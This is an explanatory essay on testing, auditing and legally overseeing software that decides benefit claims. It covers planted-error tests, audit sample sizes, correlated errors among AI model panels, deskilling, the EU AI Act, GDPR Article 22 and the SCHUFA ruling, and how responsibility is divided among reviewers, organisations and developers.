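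Airports have for years tested screeners by having X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real luggage. Under European rules, many airports retrain screeners who find too few. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners found 88% of the added threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. Screeners who recognise the fakes will score better on them than on real threats.

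Planted errors can be far easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a model that answers questions from databases. Checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, depending on the kind, while the whole system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model itself produced. An office can reduce this gap by planting copies of its own past mistakes, though these include only the mistakes that somebody found.

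It also helps to record which kinds of error reviewers miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. A claims office should therefore plant files with missing payslips as well as files with wrong figures.

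### How many decisions to audit

Planted errors test reviewers. To test the office's results, somebody has to investigate a random sample of real decisions. Suppose the true error rate is 3.4%, or 34 in 1,000, and the manager wants to show with 95% confidence that it is under 4%. The sample has to be about

1.645² × 0.034 × 0.966 / (0.04 − 0.034)² ≈ 2,500

decisions. It is so large because the gap between the true rate and the limit is only 0.6 percentage points, and the formula squares the gap. If the true rate were 3%, about 800 decisions would be enough.

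With 2,500 decisions, the manager still has only a 50% chance of success, because a random sample is about as likely to show an error rate slightly above 3.4% as slightly below it. An 80% chance would take about 6,300 decisions. If half of the sample is drawn from the 300 uncertain claims, where errors are more common, about 2,000 decisions are enough for a 50% chance.

Auditors must also be much more accurate than the people they audit. If their checks took the ordinary six minutes and were right 92% of the time, they would report about 11% of decisions as wrong when only 3.4% were. If a thorough investigation takes half an hour, 2,500 of them would occupy all five caseworkers for nearly 42 days, and few offices could spare their staff for that long. An audit of 500 decisions would take a fifth of the time, but if it found 17 errors, it would show only that the error rate is below about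 5%.

An audit of this kind tests the average number of mistakes per day. Daily totals vary by chance, so an office that averages 34 mistakes would make more than 40 on about one day in eight. The manager should state before the audit whether the limit applies to the average or to every day.

### When several approvals count as one

Because audits are expensive, an office may require several approvals instead. Suppose three people must approve every refusal, and each misses 30% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of the wrong refusals. But if they all rely on the same AI summary and it leaves out a payslip, they will probably miss the same mistakes, and the share missed by all three could stay close to 30%.

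The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for how many independent opinions k related ones are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Copies of one model are worth still less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies contributed about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters.

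Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A model that graded others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

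*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can fail together just because some questions are hard, so excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions.

When Litvak pooled the findings of all the AI reviewers, they had caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best reviewer alone, because they did not all miss the same ones. Pooling catches more errors than voting here because only one reviewer has to flag an error. It also includes every reviewer's false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

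These studies tested models, not people who take advice from them. The Anthropic study, in which specialists usually chose whichever option the agent favoured, gives reason to expect something similar in people. A manager can test this by having two reviewers separately check work containing the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 30 and their misses are independent, about nine errors will get past both. If 25 get past both, the second reviewer has caught only five that the first missed, and by Kish's formula the two are equivalent to about 1.1 independent reviewers. Some of the overlap may come from errors that are hard for everybody, but even then the second approval adds little.

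A check that doesn't start from the software's output can find errors the software misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food benefits in the United States. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions within their target for payment errors. Combining this with ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, brought 25 jurisdictions within their target.

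### What an average hides

An office can meet its standard on average and still make far more mistakes with one group than with others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily claims come from self-employed people, and the office gets 12 of those wrong, along with 22 of the other 950. The total is still 34 mistakes, but the error rate is 24% for the self-employed and 2.3% for everyone else.

Software can be uneven in ways that are harder to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 136 sets of simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, with four closely related versions of one task in each set. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large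 on this stricter test, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points on single tries.

About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got wrong. Usually a model failed only one of the four versions, and different models often failed the same one. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Asking another model would seldom have exposed that mistake.

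Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. They also did not ask people to repeat the questions. People averaged 90.8% on one version of each task, but they might also look inconsistent on the stricter test.

The claims office should report errors by type of claim and test the software with small variations. The manager can submit an old claim several times, changing the claimant's name or the order of the documents. Any change in the answer is a fault, and the manager can spot it without knowing which answer is right. An audit of 2,500 random decisions would include about 125 on claims from self-employed people, enough to reveal a 24% error rate in that group. An audit of 100 would include about five, which is too few.

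### Skills that fade

A process that passes all these tests can fail them a year later. One reason is that operators can lose their skills when reliable automation gives them little practice. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" implies that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others at four Polish centres, where 19 experienced doctors began using software that marks possible growths. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage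 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed, and that adjusting for the known differences may not have removed the problem. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not change significantly, and neither did the number of advanced adenomas.

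van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offered another interpretation. When software reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and may attend to others more, which becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied to their critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

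Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill in a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each examination.

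The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, their result is weak evidence that an office using its software every day would avoid such a loss. The Norwegian figures are also imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

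Skill is probably fading if results without the software get worse while results with it hold steady. An office that measures only results with the software will miss this. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend auditing performance with and without the software separately and scheduling regular work with it switched off. Sánchez also calls for measuring both directly. The claims office's caseworkers already decide uncertain claims unaided, but they never practise on the other 700, which they would have to handle if the software failed. Each caseworker could decide 100 old claims of all kinds every quarter. Together the 500 results would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, enough to distinguish 92% accuracy from 88%. One person's 100 results would have a margin of over five points, too wide to judge that person fairly.

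### Shortcuts that become the standard

Accuracy can also fall even when nobody has lost any skill. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes a constant trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. People rarely have time to follow every procedure in full, so they skip steps that seldom matter. This usually works and keeps the organisation running. After an accident, an investigator may call a shortcut reckless even though it had worked hundreds of times before.

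Suppose caseworkers stop opening the tax record, which saves a minute per file, and that the record would have corrected a wrong answer in one file in 50. Across 300 files a day, skipping it adds six mistakes and raises the office's daily average from 34 to 40. The office now finishes the day's work early, and its average is still within the limit, but exactly at it.

Caseworkers may be checking less carefully if their checks get shorter and they open fewer documents while the claims stay the same. They may also have become more skilled. To tell the two apart, the manager can have someone repeat a random sample of recent checks, following every step of the written procedure, and count how often the skipped steps change the answer. If they never do, the office should officially drop them. If they change it in one file in 50, the manager knows how many errors result from saving that time.

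Shortcuts become harder to question the longer nothing goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers and managers knew that seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, but they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk because those flights had returned safely. The investors in Selten's simulated financial institution made a similar mistake when they took more risk during quiet periods.

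A period without failures is weak evidence about how often rare failures occur. If a shortcut causes one serious failure in 10,000 files and the office handles 300 such files a day, the office has a 55% chance of getting through a month of 20 working days without one. At 95% confidence, a month of 6,000 files without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 2,000. Complaints are also an unreliable warning, because many claimants who are wrongly refused will not appeal.

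The manager can look for recurring exceptions, repeatedly postponed audits, and limits that rise after a bad result. It is harder to notice when auditors begin to excuse what they used to count as mistakes, because the reported error rate can look steady while the work gets worse. To detect this, the manager can mix some old decisions, unmarked, into each new audit and compare the new verdicts with the original ones. If auditors now pass decisions they once failed, the standard has slipped.

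## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law on human oversight

If auditors begin to pass decisions they once failed, somebody has to be responsible for noticing. European and British law partly address this by requiring human oversight, meaning that people monitor the software and have the power to correct or stop it. The laws assume that these people understand the software, resist its influence and step in when needed. Caseworkers in the claims office each handle 60 files a day, with six minutes per file, so the manager has to work out which of these duties they can perform and what would prove it.

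### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. *Article 14* (European Commission online edition) covers human oversight and mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops or supplies the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things that the article lists. Article 14 therefore gives caseworkers powers but does not make them personally liable for how well they use those powers.

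Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and to monitor it for faults. A caseworker can learn the limits from a page of error rates by type of claim, but can't monitor the software by working through files. Each caseworker handles about eight claims a day that the software got wrong. If a fault raised this to ten, even someone who could see every recommendation couldn't tell the increase from ordinary daily variation. To detect it, somebody has to add up the results from all five desks over several weeks. The office could get good evidence of how well its monitoring works by running a deliberately damaged copy of the software on old claims and recording how long the fault takes to detect.

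Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A training certificate shows that caseworkers have heard of it, but people who know about the problem can still follow wrong advice, as physicians trained in AI literacy did in the trial. The share of planted errors that caseworkers catch is better evidence. The office could also cite its practice of hiding the software's answer on the 300 uncertain claims, which leaves caseworkers with no advice to rely on.

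The provider must enable overseers to interpret the output correctly. The office can give caseworkers a short test on what the confidence scores mean, and compare the scores with audited results to show whether they are calibrated.

Overseers need the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system. Suppose the office showed caseworkers the software's answers and asked them to spend three minutes explaining in writing each answer they overrode, but not those they accepted. Explaining the 58 or so disagreements expected on the 300 uncertain claims would take 174 minutes, as long as 29 full checks, so caseworkers would have a strong reason not to override. A log of overrides that took effect would be useful evidence of whether they used their power. If it contained only two or three a day, caseworkers would almost certainly be following the software.

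Lastly, overseers must be able to intervene or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. A button is easy to provide, but pressing it would leave 700 of the day's 1,000 claims waiting, because the caseworkers could decide only 300 without the software. A manager who has promised same-day answers may wait too long to press it. The office could show that overseers can stop the system in practice by rehearsing a stop, with a written plan for who may order it, which claims come first and where extra staff would come from.

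Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and with exceptions for policing and border control.

The organisation that uses the software, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell claimants that the system is helping to decide their claims. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often assume that an organisation chart is enough to document oversight.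 A chart shows who has the job, but to show that caseworkers have support, the claims office would also need a rota that gives each of them 360 minutes for 60 files.

### When these duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the claims office. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use have longer to comply.

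| Software in a public claims office | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Goes into use on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| In use earlier, but its design changes significantly after that date | From the change |
| In use earlier, with no significant change | By 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities. A private company with an older, unchanged system would not have these duties at all.

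The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An office could therefore comply by offering a course, even if nobody's decisions improved.

### When a score counts as the decision

The delay does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. European regulators have long held that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22, as LOTI's report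 on human oversight, *Humans in the lead* (2026), explains.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

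The court rejected that defence in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by purely automated means.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because a low one led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It also said a narrower reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

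If an outside company supplied the claims office with scores and caseworkers nearly always followed them, that company could be making automated decisions about claimants. The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so the office's best defence would be evidence of independent judgement, such as the override log. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because caseworkers who never saw the software's answers would still reach the same answer on most claims.

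The other 700 claims are a clearer case, since the software decides them alone and each decision has legal effects. Consent is a doubtful basis when people depend on the money, so in the EU the office would need a national law that authorises the arrangement and sets out safeguards. According to the CJEU, these must include at least the right to reach a person, to express a view and to challenge the decision. The office would also have to explain how the software reached its result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a ruling from February 2025 under which an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation considers these a trade secret, it has to put that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

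These rights take up caseworkers' time. If the 700 confident decisions include 200 refusals and one in ten of the refused claimants asks for a human review, the office has to make 20 more full checks a day. If it made time for them by skipping 20 checks of uncertain claims, it would make about one more mistake on those claims, although the reviews would also correct some wrongful refusals.

The office might try to escape Article 22 by having caseworkers glance at every confident decision. The earlier calculation suggests that spending one minute on each would raise mistakes from 34 a day to about 44. A regulator could still dismiss these reviews as token gestures, in which case the office would have broken both its own standard and the law.

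Regulators enforce the rule. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending drivers automatically without adequate human review, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

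The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the old rules generally banned automated decisions, with exceptions, while the new ones, which took effect on 5 February 2026, allow them with safeguards. The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) entitles people to information about a significant automated decision and requires that they be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, so automating a decision on a disability claim that includes medical records would need either explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest.

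A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what the person involved should do and have:

- They review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it.
- They have the discretion and authority to change it.
- They have enough training to understand the system's logic, output and limits.
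- They consider the data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision, so it is not enough to have designed the system or to make occasional spot checks. If the office fully checked only a daily sample of ten confident claims, the other 690 would still be automated decisions.

The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person took part. For the 300 uncertain claims, the office could record which documents the caseworker opened and show that the decision came before the letter went out. Opening a document does not prove that the caseworker read it, so the office should keep the results of planted-error tests alongside these records. For the other 700, it would need copies of the notices to claimants and a log of how many asked for a person, how long they waited and how many decisions changed.

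The British test and the office's standard measure different things. Caseworkers could review every uncertain claim in the approved way and still leave 45 mistakes a day, while an office with only 20 mistakes a day could break the law by giving claimants no way to reach a person. Because accuracy does not make up for breaking the law, the manager has to treat the law as a further aspiration level that a design must meet.

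### The right to decide and control over the decision

A person may also have every power the law requires and still have little influence. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A person with formal authority can lack real authority whenever someone else knows more.

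In their model, a manager and a subordinate have to choose a project. Some projects are very bad, so a manager who knows nothing about them prefers doing nothing to picking one at random. The manager learns which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A manager who has learned this makes the choice. One who has not will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests overlap enough. The manager therefore has real authority with probability E, and the subordinate has it with probability

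(1 − E) × e

Suppose the claims manager signs a list each morning that ranks the 1,000 claims by the software's confidence. The list determines which 300 go to a caseworker. The software ranks every claim, so e is 1. If the manager knows enough to judge the position of 50 claims, E is 0.05. The manager has formal authority over the whole list but real authority over only 5% of it. The software has no interests of its own, so the ranking of the other 95% depends largely on choices its developers made, such as which data it uses.

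Approving a well-informed proposal is sensible when both sides want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole showed that a manager who interferes less can get more effort from subordinates, because their work is more likely to affect the outcome. This doesn't apply to software, but it might apply to caseworkers, who would have less reason to investigate a file thoroughly if the manager or the software regularly overruled them.

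A manager's signature may still mislead anyone who later asks who made the decision. Tony Bader, a company co-founder, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that organisations should record what the software ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. The manager could also test the approval step by having a colleague move ten claims to obviously wrong places on the list. If the manager signs the list without correcting it, the approval step is not improving the ranking.

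Information can also be lost before it reaches the person who signs. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this "qualification attrition". For example, a developer's test report might state that 40 of the software's 50 errors fall among its 300 least certain claims, but that the test included few self-employed people. An analyst's summary includes the first point but omits the second, and the manager approves the design. Each of them may have worked competently, yet the approval depends on a condition the manager never saw. Hill offers a theory and has not tested how often this happens. A simple precaution is to put the main assumptions on the approval form.

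### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, whose experiment with Chen on pretrial risk scores came up earlier, takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight they prescribe. The evidence suggested to him that people generally can't. A rule that requires oversight anyway gives false reassurance, because an agency can adopt flawed or controversial software on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes.

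The rule also shifts blame to the caseworker. After a wrongful refusal, the supplier can point out that its software only made a recommendation, and the agency that a caseworker approved it. SCHUFA defended itself in a similar way. Yet the caseworker may have had less than two minutes to review the file. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

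Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the software for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the software only with approval. The claims office would have to publish its reasons for automating 700 decisions and its evidence that caseworkers are right on 92% of the rest.

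One could reply that imperfect software with imperfect oversight may still improve on what came before. The old office made 80 mistakes a day and the new one makes 34. Green's proposal lets an agency use such figures in its justification, but they would not settle whether a program should decide benefit claims at all.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve people. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several others, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and giving them someone who can be held to account. A caseworker might do these things well even while missing many errors. But an office that keeps caseworkers for these reasons should not promise that they will catch the software's mistakes.

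People who approve a stream of recommendations often do badly, while people who decided only the uncertain cases in the fact-checking experiment improved on the software. This weakens the general claim that people can't oversee software, but supports Green's demand that each agency produce evidence for its own oversight arrangement.

The hardest objection for Green to answer is that institutions have limited attention too. An agency can fill a justification with reassuring text, and few people will study a calibration test. Public review could become another approval step that nobody has time to do properly. It would work better if agencies had to publish a few figures that outsiders could check, such as the limit on mistakes and the share of planted errors caught.

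The AI Act avoids part of Green's criticism by giving duties to suppliers and organisations instead of relying only on the reviewer. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch.

### Reviewer, organisation or developer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the claims office, that could be any of three parties. The table starts from the usual 34 mistakes a day and changes one thing at a time.

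| What goes wrong | Mistakes that day | Who could most easily prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker guesses on 20 of the day's 60 files and gets half of them wrong | About 42 | The caseworker |
| The manager moves one caseworker to other work but still expects 300 checks, and accuracy falls to 88% | 46 | The organisation |
| An update distorts the confidence scores, so only 30 of the software's 50 errors are among the lowest 300 | 44 | The developer |

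Each failure breaks the limit of 40, and a wrongly refused claimant could not tell the failures apart. If the law held only the reviewing caseworker responsible, the second and third failures would continue, because the caseworker controls neither the staffing nor the scores.

Reviewers have information that nobody else has because they read the file, and some personal responsibility gives them a reason to read it properly. It is fair to hold them responsible for doing honest work in the time they have. Holding them responsible for every error they miss would punish some of them for bad luck, and might lead them to overturn correct answers to protect themselves.

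Developers know how the software works and can correct a fault once for every customer, so they are the obvious party to test updates, disclose error rates and make the scores explainable. The SCHUFA judgment shows why a duty to explain must apply to them. But a developer doesn't know how many caseworkers an office employs or whether its claimants resemble those in the test data.

Only the organisation can combine the two kinds of information. It also chooses the software, sets the workload, can afford an audit and can stop the system. This is the best case for giving it the main responsibility for results, with the developer responsible for the information it supplies and the reviewer for the work on each file. The organisation could have prevented two of the three failures cheaply by running each update on old claims before installing it, which would have exposed the distorted scores. But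 it also benefits from low staff costs, so somebody outside the organisation has to be able to see the results.

### People around the software

A division of duties can still fail if the people involved don't talk to each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight comes from relationships among people more than from one person's relationship with a machine. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction. On this view, a caseworker learns to recognise doubtful claims partly by discussing claims with colleagues, and loses some of that ability if the software's output looks certain enough to make those discussions seem unnecessary.

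Banks also considers professionals' relationships with developers and with the people they make decisions about. Caseworkers may notice that the software often misreads seasonal workers' income, but the developer can correct this only if someone reports it. A claimant may know that a payslip is missing because an employer went bankrupt, which a caseworker could not learn from the file.

The essay draws its argument from research on expertise and does not test whether closer relationships reduce mistakes. Closer relationships can also weaken independent judgement, because caseworkers who discuss every claim before deciding may start making the same errors. The office can avoid most of this problem by having them decide separately first and discuss disagreements and overturned appeals afterwards. A weekly hour of discussion for all five caseworkers would take 300 minutes of staff time, enough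 for 50 full checks. At the usual error rates, losing those checks would add between two and three mistakes a week, which a small gain in accuracy from the discussion would offset.

Relationships are hard to write into law, and saying that "everyone works together" can leave nobody responsible. The manager can make these relationships more definite by naming the person who receives fault reports from caseworkers, setting a deadline for the developer's reply, and recording what changed as a result.
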